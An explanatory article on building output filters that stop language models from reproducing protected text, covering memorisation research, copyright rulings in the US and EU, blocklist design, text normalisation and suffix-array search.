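# Blocking verbatim copies of protected text in language model output with suffix arrays and Bloom filters

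## How language models repeat text, and what an output filter does

An output filter is a program that checks what a language model has written before the user sees it. One kind compares each answer with a list of protected texts, such as novels, song lyrics and news articles, and blocks passages that match. The company that runs the model (the provider) keeps the list. Providers have a legal reason to block copies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, and a growing number of them concern what a model produced rather than what went into its training.

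Comparing output with a few pages of protected text is easy, but a filter that covers a large library needs an index, which can be a suffix array or a Bloom filter. A suffix array is a sorted list of every starting position in a text, which lets a program find any passage exactly by binary search. A Bloom filter is a compact array of bits used to check whether an item is possibly in a set or certainly not in it. Both structures test for exact matches, which causes most of the difficulties with these output filters.

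### Tokens, sampling and memorisation

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks represented as numbers. A run of n consecutive tokens is an n-gram, though some authors count n-grams in words instead. In ordinary English, 50 tokens is roughly 37 words, according to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

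The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random from the more probable ones (sampling). *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) borrows an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in which a model given "Twinkle twinkle" will most likely continue with "little star" because those words usually follow in public text.

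These probabilities come from training. A program takes a passage, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) so that the correct token becomes more likely. Over a vast number of passages, the model learns grammar and many facts about the world. But the Copyright Office observes that nothing in the procedure seems to restrict it to general patterns, and training can also make the model better at predicting one particular sentence. The Office cites a test of Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which was written to be grammatical but meaningless. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20% and each later word more than 90%, figures that general knowledge of English would hardly produce.

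The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage of $\ell$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ after a prompt $p$:

$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the model's probability for the next token. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the passage comes out whole about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token it comes out about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.5 about once in $10^{15}$. A long exact copy needs near-certainty at almost every step, and so it is good evidence that the model met the passage in training.

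Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce a passage of its training text from its weights. Lemley and Cooper regret the word a little because it suggests a student preparing for an exam, and they stress that it is a technical term. The weights hold statistical relationships, not a file of the text. When the model does produce the passage, researchers call this extraction. The result may be a verbatim reproduction, which repeats the source token for token, or a near-verbatim copy, which a reader would recognise as the source although some tokens differ.

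People disagree about how far memorisation amounts to storing a copy. Google told the Copyright Office that the model contains no copy of its training data. The Office answered that if a model generates a passage that was not in the prompt, the passage must exist in some form in the weights. Courts will have to decide the legal consequences. The designer of a filter does not need to settle this question, because a filter checks only the model's output.

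### What makes a model repeat its training text

The standard measurements come from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Carlini, Lee and colleagues. They took passages from the Pile, a public collection of books, web pages and code, and gave the opening of each to models trained on the Pile. A passage counted as extractable if greedy decoding then produced the next 50 tokens exactly. In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and a model has memorised the sequence if it produces the digits when given the first four words. Three conditions raised the rate of extraction, each log-linearly, meaning that the rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the condition was multiplied by a fixed factor.

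Larger models completed more of the passages. Across GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share completed. Larger models also predict unseen text better, so GPT-2, a family of models of similar size trained on different data, served as a control. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while the comparable GPT-Neo model completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases.

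The second condition is repetition in the training data. Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, but far more often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. The pattern is similar when models generate text freely, without anyone trying to draw out a particular passage. The models in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) seldom copied more than ten tokens in a row, but GPT-2 occasionally copied passages of over 1,000 words from its training set. Three models produced the same 100-word passage, which had occurred 56 times in their training data.

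A model is also more likely to repeat a passage when the prompt contains more of the original text. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the test passages when prompted with 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when prompted with 450 tokens. A user who pastes in a page of a novel is much more likely to receive the next page than one who asks for it by title.

These percentages are not rates for ordinary text, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-sampled repeated passages. They estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its entire training set, the 825-gigabyte Pile.

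Observational work of this kind cannot easily separate repetition from other properties of a text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by training models themselves and inserting chosen passages up to 256 times. Their models with 8 billion parameters memorised passages after fewer repeats than those with 1 billion, in line with the earlier result. The number of repeats also mattered relative to the size of the training set, since passages inserted equally often were memorised less strongly by a model trained on 500 billion tokens than by one trained on 100 billion. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training was no longer memorised in the finished model, while text confined to the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout.

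They inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training data at controlled rates and found no noticeable difference in memorisation in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger. If that holds for much bigger models, which is uncertain, famous books are at risk of being memorised mainly because so many copies and quotations of them are in circulation.

Later work on training and safety has not eliminated the problem. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes production models with safety measures as still vulnerable to extraction, and researchers have extracted nearly complete books from commercial systems.

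### Recalled copies and retrieved copies

A model can also copy text that it never memorised. Many assistants search the web while answering. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds their text to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The Copyright Office gives the example of Anthropic's assistant Claude answering a question about the 2024 Emmy awards from articles by CBS, Billboard and others. Once an article is in the prompt, the model can copy a paragraph from it even if the paragraph was never in its training data.

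Recalled and retrieved copies look identical on the screen. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) cites CNN's May 2026 complaint against the search company Perplexity as an example of retrieval. The complaint describes a browser assistant reproducing text from a paywalled article while the request to subscribe was still showing. Lawyers care about the difference because recall implicates the training and the model, while retrieval implicates the crawler and the search index.

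An output filter can catch both, because it compares the output with the protected text and needs no information about the output's source. However, it can only catch text that is on its list. For novels, the provider can compile the list once and keep it current. News is harder because an assistant can retrieve an article minutes after publication, and the filter cannot catch copies of that article until the provider adds it to the list.

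### The four parts of a filter

The blocklist is the collection of protected texts, or of n-grams taken from them. The index makes the blocklist quick to search. The matching rule defines what counts as copying, usually by setting a match length, which is the shortest run of identical text that the filter treats as a copy. The last part is the action the filter takes after a match.

Suppose a provider protects an invented novel called *The Green Ledger*, which opens: "The lighthouse keeper counted the gulls each morning and wrote the number in a green ledger." The provider sets the match length at eight words. The software normalises the text before indexing it, removing differences of case, spacing, punctuation and encoding so that a changed capital or comma doesn't prevent a match. The sentence has sixteen words, so the software indexes nine runs of eight, beginning with "the lighthouse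 keeper counted the gulls each morning".

A user now asks how the novel begins, and the model, which has memorised the opening, starts its answer with "It begins like this: The lighthouse keeper counted the gulls each". The software holds the sentence back while the model writes, normalises it in the same way and looks up the latest eight words each time a new one arrives. After "each", those words are "this the lighthouse keeper counted the gulls each", which is not in the index. When the model adds "morning", the latest eight words match the first entry in the index. This satisfies the rule, so the software discards the sentence and shows a notice that it cannot quote the book, perhaps with an offer to summarise the opening. The software would do the same if the model had copied the sentence from a web page.

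GitHub's *Code referencing*, the documentation for a feature of the coding assistant Copilot, describes a working filter with the same parts. The software compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. It typically finds a match for under 1% of suggestions. Customers can either block matching suggestions or see them along with the repositories where the code occurs and any licences detected.

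### Measures that act elsewhere

A provider can also change the model itself to reduce copying. Removing duplicates before training reduces the repetition that drives memorisation, though Carlini and colleagues still found some memorised passages that had only a few copies. Further training can teach a model to refuse requests for protected text or to avoid reproducing text it has memorised. In *ParaPO* (2025), such training lowered one model's overlap with its training data in runs of eleven tokens from 16.8 to 12.3, while overlap in runs of five barely changed. Unlearning adjusts the weights of a trained model to remove chosen passages. Somebody must first select those passages, and *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) is about that problem.

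An output filter can block copying from an article the assistant has just retrieved, which removing duplicates from the training data and unlearning cannot do. A provider can also add a book to the filter's blocklist without retraining the model. But the filter is part of the provider's system, so anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own computer runs them without it.

### Two errors and a limit

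A false positive occurs when the filter flags text that it should have allowed. In a Bloom filter, a hash collision can cause this by making the filter report an n-gram as "possibly in the set" when nobody entered it. The more common worry is probably a real match with text that is free to use. For example, Suzanne Collins's novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" (1845), as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues discovered when they used the book in an experiment for *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026). A provider that put the whole novel on its blocklist would also block the lines quoted from Poe, which anyone may use.

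Short runs of output can also match existing text without being copied, because language is predictable. Cooper and colleagues gave a model the openings of Wikipedia passages that it had seen in training and of comparable passages written after its training ended. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had seen and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data after all. A filter with a match length of ten tokens would therefore flag a fair amount of text that the model had not copied.

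The opposite error is a miss, where the filter lets copied protected text through. Some misses happen because the blocklist doesn't contain the text. The share of text needing protection that is on the blocklist is called its coverage. Other misses happen because the model changes a few words. If it writes "every morning" instead of "each morning", the filter still catches the keeper's sentence, because a run of nine copied words remains. If it also writes "total" instead of "number", the longest remaining run is six words, and the filter lets the sentence through even though fourteen of its sixteen words are unchanged.

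A shorter match length would catch that version but also flag more innocent text. At any setting, the filter is limited because it compares strings of characters, while copyright protects an author's expression. The Copyright Office notes that the right of reproduction extends to copies with significant variations if they remain substantially similar, and authors control translations too. A French translation of the keeper's sentence would share no run of words with the original, so the filter would let it through.

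## Choosing which texts to protect and how much copying to stop

A provider setting up a filter must decide which texts to put on the blocklist and how much of each the model may repeat. Copyright law is relevant to both decisions but does not settle them. Neither American nor European law gives a number of words that anyone may safely copy, and no government keeps a full list of protected works.

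### Substantial similarity in American law

An author who sues for copying in the United States must show that the defendant copied the work, because writing the same sentence independently is not infringement. The author must also show substantial similarity, which means that the defendant took enough of the work's protected expression to matter. Courts discount facts, ideas and stock phrases, which anyone may use. Federal courts in New York usually ask whether an ordinary reader would think the defendant had appropriated the work. Federal courts in California first compare particular elements, such as plot and dialogue, and then consider a reader's overall impression. Under both approaches, the importance of the copied passage counts as well as its length.

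A word limit does not account for how creative the copied words are, how much of the work they make up, or why they were copied. A twelve-word limit would treat "He put on his coat and went out into the cold night", which involves hardly any creative choice, the same as twelve words that make up most of a short poem. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, partly because those words came from the most valuable part of the book. The magazine had claimed fair use, an American defence that permits some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose, its amount and its effect on the market. Because purpose matters, a reviewer might lawfully quote more than the magazine did.

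Courts have started to apply these rules to language models. Lemley and Cooper cite a 2024 ruling that dismissed the claim that everything a model writes infringes the books used to train it, and two 2025 rulings in the litigation against OpenAI that let claims about substantially similar outputs go ahead. A plaintiff therefore has to point to particular outputs, which a filter can stop.

Output filters came up in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), in which a group of authors sued the maker of Claude. Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use. He noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to keep infringing text from reaching them, and he compared this with Google's limits on how much of a book a person can see through Google Books. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and Alsup wrote that it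 would have been a different case if they had. He therefore did not assess how well the filter worked or set a standard for output filters.

The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar view in its 2025 report, which does not bind the courts. Developers usually copy whole works for training, which tends to count against fair use. The Office thought this should count less where effective guardrails keep the model from outputting protected material. It used the term guardrails for filters on prompts and outputs, hidden instructions to the model, and training that makes copying less likely. It was less favourable to retrieval, and considered a system that summarises or abridges retrieved news articles less likely to qualify as transformative, which would favour fair use. An effective filter could thus help a provider defend its training as well as its outputs.

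### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers can demonstrate that they meet this requirement by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025; full copyright chapter at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under Measure 1.4, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". The commitment applies whether the signatory runs its own chatbot or supplies the model to another company.

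The measure doesn't mention filters or set a length for copied passages. The phrase "in an infringing manner" makes copyright law the standard, and according to a recital, following the Code is not the same as complying with that law. The drafters also wanted measures to be proportionate to a provider's size, so a start-up may presumably do less than Google. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, pointed out that the final version dropped a measure aimed at memorisation in the model itself. Under the Code, a provider may therefore leave a memorised passage in the weights and block it in the output.

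Measure 1.4 concerns training content, so it doesn't clearly cover an article that an assistant has only just retrieved. More detailed guidance may follow. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission announced a study of technologies for preventing, detecting and removing infringing AI output, and described the Code as a voluntary tool that it expects to update.

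### Nine song lyrics in Munich

A German court has gone further than the Code in a case about nine song lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies, and the Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I) decided the case in November 2025. The court's published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, and that it answered without searching the web. Some tests used custom assistants whose instructions described them as experts who could give every lyric correctly and in full. OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying its prompts repeatedly.

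The court held the companies responsible for the copies. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* relays the court's press release, in which the judges reasoned that the companies had chosen the lyrics as training data and were responsible for the design of the models and for what the models memorised. A user who provokes a copy can become responsible for it instead, but the court did not think that simple prompts amounted to provocation.

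The wording of the order is the most awkward part of the judgment for a filter designer, because it bans output of the lyrics "in whole or in part", including altered versions, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The chatbot had reproduced the lyrics with changes. GEMA maintained that the model had memorised the lyrics perfectly and that random sampling had introduced the changes. If so, a chatbot's normal operation can produce small differences that an exact-match filter would miss. The court granted the order even though it noted that researchers have no method that prevents such outputs in every case.

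According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report from the music site laut.de, the judgment was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, when the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno.

### Whether the model is itself a copy

According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the Munich court found two infringements, treating both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics shown to the user as reproductions. In the same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about the model itself, holding in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image-generating model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

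American courts have not yet ruled on when a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect them to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy only if the work is easy to extract in the outputs. They call that result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in several of these cases, including *Bartz*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

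How much a filter would help under that test depends on whether a court examines the service people use or only the model's weights. A filter makes extraction through the service harder, so a court examining the service is less likely to find a copy. If the court examines only the weights, the filter is irrelevant, and the court would have to decide how easily an expert could extract the work without it. In Munich, the judges inferred memorisation by comparing the outputs of simple prompts with the original lyrics. A good filter would have deprived GEMA of that evidence, although by the court's reasoning the model would still have contained the lyrics.

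### Retrieved news articles

Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, brought a case against Google that put retrieval before the EU's highest court. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), a non-binding opinion for the court, describes the publishers' worry that chatbot summaries may replace their articles and reduce their revenue. Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, an EU right over the online use of news publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

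Under Advocate General Szpunar's test, summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), anyone may repeat facts. A chatbot can infringe if it gets past a paywall or another technical barrier, or if its answer reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. An output filter can help prevent this kind of reuse but not the unlawful access, which happens before the model writes anything.

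In Szpunar's view, a provider is liable if infringement is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter infringement credibly and effectively. That gives providers a reason to install a filter and keep evidence that it works. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar also rejects the idea that paraphrase automatically makes an answer lawful, so an exact-match filter may not satisfy him on its own.

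In Like Company's own example, Google's chatbot was asked to summarise the company's article about a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The chatbot described a pool 25 metres long that was not in the article. Szpunar thought this answer probably did not infringe. The judges have not yet decided the case.

The press publishers' right exempts "very short extracts", but the directive does not define how short they must be. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, that the right does not cover summaries that paraphrase within that limit.

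### The 160-character limit

A 2021 German law on platforms where users upload material treats up to 160 characters of text as a minor use. *LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024) uses this figure in an experiment on copying by language models. The paper's collection of forty books has about 22 million characters and 4.9 million tokens, or 4.5 characters per token, so 160 characters is about 36 tokens.

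The act creates only a presumption that an exception to copyright, such as the one for quotation, covers an upload. The platform must presume this if the upload stays within the limit and meets other conditions, which include using less than half of the work, combining it with other material, and earning at most insignificant income from it. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the act covers upload platforms and not language models, though they think its logic carries over. Even if a court agreed that it does, a paid assistant would have trouble meeting the income condition.

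Shorter copying is not generally safe in Europe either. In *Infopaq* (2009) the Court of Justice held that copyright can protect an extract of eleven words if it expresses its author's own intellectual creation. Mueller and colleagues add that European copyright law has no general exception for copying trivial amounts, and they reject a fifty-word threshold from earlier research because it was based on common practice and had no legal basis. The opening sentence of *The Green Ledger*, the invented novel from the earlier example, has only 92 characters, so a filter set at 160 would let all of it through.

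Longer copying can be lawful too. The European quotation exception covers verbatim text that a writer uses to illustrate a point, defend an opinion or make a comparison, if it is part of a newly created text. Quotation marks alone are not enough. An essay on *The Green Ledger* might properly quote 300 characters of it, but reciting only that passage on request would probably not qualify, and a program that counts matching characters cannot distinguish the two cases.

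The figure is still useful for comparing models or choosing answers for a person to review. As a limit on copying, it suits some texts better than others, because 36 tokens are about a tenth of a 250-word song lyric but only about 0.03% of a 100,000-word novel. A provider could reasonably set a stricter rule for lyrics and poems than for novels.

### Four possible blocklists

The widest blocklist is the entire training set. It includes everything the model could have memorised, and nobody has to decide in advance which texts matter. It is also enormous. With a match length of $n$ tokens, a text of $N$ tokens contributes

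$$N - n + 1$$

runs, or nearly one for every token. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would contribute almost 10 trillion runs before the provider removed duplicates. A library of 100,000 novels, each of 100,000 words, would contribute about 13.5 billion.

The training set's contents are a bigger problem than its size. It also holds statutes, recipes, software licences and the works of Shakespeare, so a filter that treated all of it as protected would stop an assistant from quoting the law or reciting a sonnet. The filter would also miss anything published after the training data was collected, such as this morning's newspaper. A company that runs someone else's downloadable model often can't use this option because the developer has not released the training data.

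The provider can shrink the list by keeping only text that occurs repeatedly in the training set, as the experimental filter MemFree does. A model is most likely to have memorised these passages. But repetition is of little use in working out who owns a text, because the most repeated passages are often ones that anyone may copy, such as prayers, legal notices and famous lines from old books.

A third approach is to list works that rightsholders have named. A publisher can supply a clean file of each book, proof of ownership and a contact for disputes. A court order may also identify works exactly, as the Munich order did with nine lyrics attached to the claim. Signatories of the EU Code already need a channel for complaints that they have broken their commitments, and they could use it to receive blocklist requests too. Measure 1.5 of the copyright chapter requires them to handle "sufficiently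 precise and adequately substantiated" complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but the Code doesn't require them to add every work named in a complaint to a blocklist.

A list built from requests favours authors who have publishers, lawyers or collecting societies, and it leaves out authors who have never heard of the filter. The provider also has to check each request, because someone might falsely claim to own an old text or try to keep an embarrassing document from being quoted.

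Retrieved sources need a different kind of list. When an assistant fetches pages to answer a question, the software already has their text and can index it for the length of the conversation. The list is tiny and always current, and the provider can build it without an agreement with the publisher. But the source of a page doesn't establish who owns its text, so the list may block a government notice that the assistant ought to quote exactly. The list also doesn't stop the model from reproducing a novel it memorized in training.

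For a general-purpose assistant, the best texts to protect first are works named by rightsholders and pages fetched during the conversation. Each group covers copies that the other misses, and the provider can explain why each text is included. Staff can then use repetition counts to find popular works that nobody has named, such as a bestselling novel whose publisher never contacted the provider. The whole training set is more useful for studying what a model copies than as a blocklist.

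### Why no complete register exists

No official list of everything under copyright exists for a provider to download, because copyright doesn't depend on registration. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protects a work from its creation without any formality. A private letter, a forum post and a novel all qualify if they are original enough.

Even in the United States, which has a registration system, the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in June 2026. His article, which Techdirt republished, opposed a Californian bill that would require developers to identify the registered works in their training data. He added that some owners can register a work without depositing a sample that the public can view. Online, information about ownership is often missing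 or impossible to verify. These gaps are a bigger problem for a filter, which needs the words of each work as well as its title.

The European Commission is finalising a study of a possible register based on content fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a work so that software can recognise it. Rightsholders would use the register to record that they do not want their works mined for data, including for AI training. It would help identify those works but would omit protected works whose owners had not opted out. Whether a filter could use the fingerprints would depend on their design, because a code computed from a whole book cannot identify one copied paragraph.

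### Texts the filter should let through

Works in the public domain should stay off the blocklist, but a work's status varies by country. A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh* (1926) has been free to copy in the United States since 2022. Milne died in 1956, and EU copyright generally lasts until the end of the seventieth year after the author's death, so the text is protected there until the end of 2026. Each blocklist entry therefore needs an expiry date for each country, and the software has to use the date for the country whose rules apply to the user. A new translation of an old book, or a new introduction to it, has its own copyright and expiry date.

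It is safer to keep licensed works on the blocklist, and record the permitted length, products, attribution and end date beside each one, than to delete them. Licence terms vary. One publisher may allow an assistant to show two sentences with a link, while another allows training but no display. If the provider deleted the first publisher's works from the blocklist, the model could reproduce an entire article. Open licences also have terms, and many Creative Commons licences require credit to the author.

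Quotations inside protected works, such as the lines of Poe in Collins's novel or a politician's speech in a newspaper, are harder to handle. One remedy is to compare each new entry with a collection of free texts and drop any run of words that occurs in both. Suppose *The Green Ledger* quotes twenty words of an old hymn, and the match length is eight words. The software removes the thirteen runs that lie wholly within the hymn. It keeps the fourteen that combine words from the hymn with the novelist's own.

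The collection of free texts must not include protected ones. If the provider built it from the open web, the software would treat any pirated copy of *The Green Ledger* as evidence that the novel was free and remove the novel from the list of protected texts. Old books with a known publication date and official documents that the provider has checked are safer sources.

News is harder, because the quoted words may be as recent as the article. Text that appears in several newspapers on the same day could be a politician's statement or a report that an agency such as Reuters owns and licenses to all of them. Counting newspapers can't distinguish the two. The software can look for quotation marks and a named speaker, and compare the words with the original speech or press release where one is available. Editors would have to settle some of the remaining cases by hand.

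### Normalisation and editions

Once the provider has chosen the texts, it has to clean and normalise them before indexing, because a small fault at this stage can hide most of a copied sentence from the filter. Suppose a scanned copy of *The Green Ledger* splits "morning" across two lines, and the software reads it as "morn" and "ing". The opening sentence has nine runs of eight words, and "morning" is its eighth word, so eight of the nine runs are indexed incorrectly. If the model copied the sentence exactly, the filter would find no match until the final word completed the last run, "and wrote the number in a green ledger". The provider can prevent such failures by rejoining words split across lines and removing page numbers and running headers.

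Text that looks the same can be encoded differently, which can cause the filter to miss a copy. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Printed books often join "f" and "i" in a single symbol, which some scans preserve. Standard Unicode normalisation can resolve both differences. It doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin letter that looks like it, so the provider needs an extra table to catch that substitution.

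The software should turn the model's output back into characters and normalise those before dividing them into words or tokens for comparison. This order matters when the filter counts tokens, because a model may divide "Lighthouse" at the start of a sentence differently from "lighthouse" in the middle of one. If the filter uses the model's own tokens, the provider must rebuild the index when it adopts a model with a different vocabulary. A filter that compares words avoids this.

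Normalisation can also erase real differences. Removing apostrophes turns "we're" into "were". This rarely matters when seven neighbouring words must also match, but it would matter more if the match length were very short.

Such rules don't remove every difference between editions. The first Harry Potter book has a philosopher's stone in Britain and a sorcerer's stone in the United States. Mueller and colleagues used fuzzy matching, which tolerates a changed or missing word if the two words before it match. In their example, "one green apple" counts as similar to "one green banana" but not to "two green bananas". This let them cover several editions with one copy of each book. They did not expect it to work across translations, which differ far more than editions do.

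A filter that accepts only exact matches has to include each edition, but extra editions add few entries because they share most of their runs. With a match length of eight words, replacing one word with another creates at most eight new runs. If the American edition of a 100,000-word novel changes 500 separate words, it adds at most 4,000 runs to the original's roughly 100,000. Converting spellings such as "colour" to "color" before indexing would reduce that number further.

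### Adding and removing works

A blocklist changes all the time as publishers issue new books, newspapers revise articles, licences start and end, and copyrights expire. When a newspaper revises an article, the provider should probably keep the earlier version listed, since the model may have learned that one.

Removing a work from the list requires care because works share text. If two listed novels quote the same protected song and the provider removes one novel, deleting every run found in it would also remove protection from the lyrics in the other. The software should delete a run only when no remaining entry contains it, so it needs a record of which works contain each run. The simplest safeguard is a master file, separate from the index, that holds each text with its owner, edition, licence, expiry dates and reason for inclusion. Staff correct the master file and rebuild the index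 from it. They can also look up which work caused a block when a rightsholder or user disputes it.

### Coverage

Coverage sets a ceiling on what the filter can catch. Suppose the blocklist contains 80% of the relevant works, and the filter catches 95% of the exact copies that the model makes of listed works. If the model copies listed and unlisted works equally often, the filter catches

$$0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$$

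or 76% of exact copies. Out of 1,000 copies, 800 come from listed works and the filter catches 760 of them. It lets 240 through, and 200 of those pass because nobody had listed the work. A perfect matching program would raise the total only to 80%, while extending the list to 90% of the works would raise it to 85.5% with the same program.

The assumption that the model copies all works equally often is doubtful, since models memorise repeated text more readily and users ask for famous books more than obscure ones. A filter that lists 80% of the works catches about 90% of copies if those works are the popular ones and account for 95% of the copying, but only 47.5% if they are mostly obscure and account for half of it. A provider should therefore weight coverage by how often its model copies each work, which it can estimate by comparing a sample of outputs with a collection of texts wider than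 its blocklist.

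## Searching the protected texts with a suffix array

Once the provider has a clean blocklist, the filter needs a quick way to check whether any run of words in the model's answer also occurs in the protected texts. Reading 100,000 books for every answer would take too long. A suffix array avoids this by putting everything in alphabetical order beforehand, much as a dictionary does.

### Building one by hand

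A suffix is everything from one position in a text to the end. "The cat sat on the mat" has six words, numbered from 0 to 5, and therefore six suffixes. The suffix at position 0 is the whole sentence and the suffix at position 5 is "mat". In alphabetical order they are:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | cat sat on the mat |
| 1 | 5 | mat |
| 2 | 3 | on the mat |
| 3 | 2 | sat on the mat |
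| 4 | 0 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 5 | 4 | the mat |

The suffix array is the middle column: 1, 5, 3, 2, 0, 4. The program doesn't store the suffixes, because it can read any of them from the text using its starting position. The suffixes of a 100,000-token book would contain about 5 billion tokens if written out in full.

An ordinary sorting program could produce this list, but it would waste a lot of work comparing overlapping suffixes. *Suffix arrays* (Manber and Myers, 1989) introduced the structure and a faster way to build it. The method first sorts the suffixes by their first word, which leaves positions 0 and 4 tied because both begin with "the". It breaks the tie using the order of the suffixes at positions 1 and 5, which begin with the next words. The first round already put "cat" before "mat", so position 0 goes before position 4. The next round sorts by four words, the one after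 that by eight, and so on, so a text of 10 billion tokens needs at most 34 rounds.

Manber and Myers, at the University of Arizona, wanted to search genetic sequences of a million symbols or more. The usual structure at the time was the suffix tree, which stores the same information in branching form and takes more space. In their test on 100,000 characters of ordinary text, the suffix array took 5 bytes per character and the most compact tree took 16.6. The array took longer to build (28.3 seconds against 5.3), but 100,000 searches took 9.5 seconds with the array and 22.4 with the tree. They learned that a project on the *Oxford English Dictionary* at the University of Waterloo had already used the basic idea.

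### Looking up a passage

To find "on the" in the table above, the program starts near the middle, at row 3. The suffix there, "sat on the mat", comes after "on the" alphabetically, so the program discards rows 3 to 5. It then tries row 1, where "mat" comes before "on the", and discards rows 0 and 1. Only row 2 remains. Its suffix begins with "on the", and its array entry gives the phrase's position in the text, 3.

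This is binary search, and each comparison halves the number of rows left. Searching a text of $N$ tokens for a passage of $m$ tokens therefore takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, each involving up to $m$ tokens. For a 50-token passage in a text of 10 billion tokens, the search takes 34 comparisons and compares at most 1,700 pairs of tokens.

Suffixes that start with the same words are next to each other in the array, so the program can also count occurrences. The suffixes starting with "the" are in rows 4 and 5, so "the" occurs twice, at positions 0 and 4. The program finds the first and last rows of the block with two binary searches, without having to scan the rows in between. If the model then adds "mat", the program only has to search those two rows for "the mat".

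Manber and Myers also showed how to avoid comparing the same tokens repeatedly. They stored how many symbols certain pairs of suffixes have in common, which cut the worst case from about $m \times \log_2 N$ comparisons of single symbols to $m + \log_2 N$. In the example, this reduces 1,700 comparisons to 84. The reduction matters less on modern computers than these figures suggest, because a computer usually fetches data in blocks of about 4,000 bytes, and fetching a block takes much longer than comparing the words in it. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine for training data that stores only the text and the plain array. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, it took about 20 milliseconds to count the occurrences of a run of two tokens and 19 milliseconds for a run of 1,000.

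### Finding the longest match and its source

A copied passage could start anywhere in an answer, so a filter has to check every position. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, found a way to get the full length of a copy with one search per position. Looking up every run of eight words would show only that the copy was at least eight words long. OLMoTrace is a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that shows users which parts of an answer occur word for word in the model's training data.

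From each position in the answer, the program searches the table for the entire rest of the answer. It rarely finds a full match, but the search ends where that text would belong in alphabetical order. Because this order groups similar openings together, the suffix that shares the most opening words with the text must be one of the two neighbours of that place. Suppose the model writes "sat on the cat", which would belong between row 2, "on the mat", and row 3, "sat on the mat". Row 2 shares no opening words with it and row 3 shares three, so the longest match is "sat on the".

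Searches from the other three positions find "on the", "the cat" and "cat". The program drops "on the" and "cat" because each is part of a longer match, and keeps "sat on the" and "the cat". A second search for each match finds every place where it occurs.

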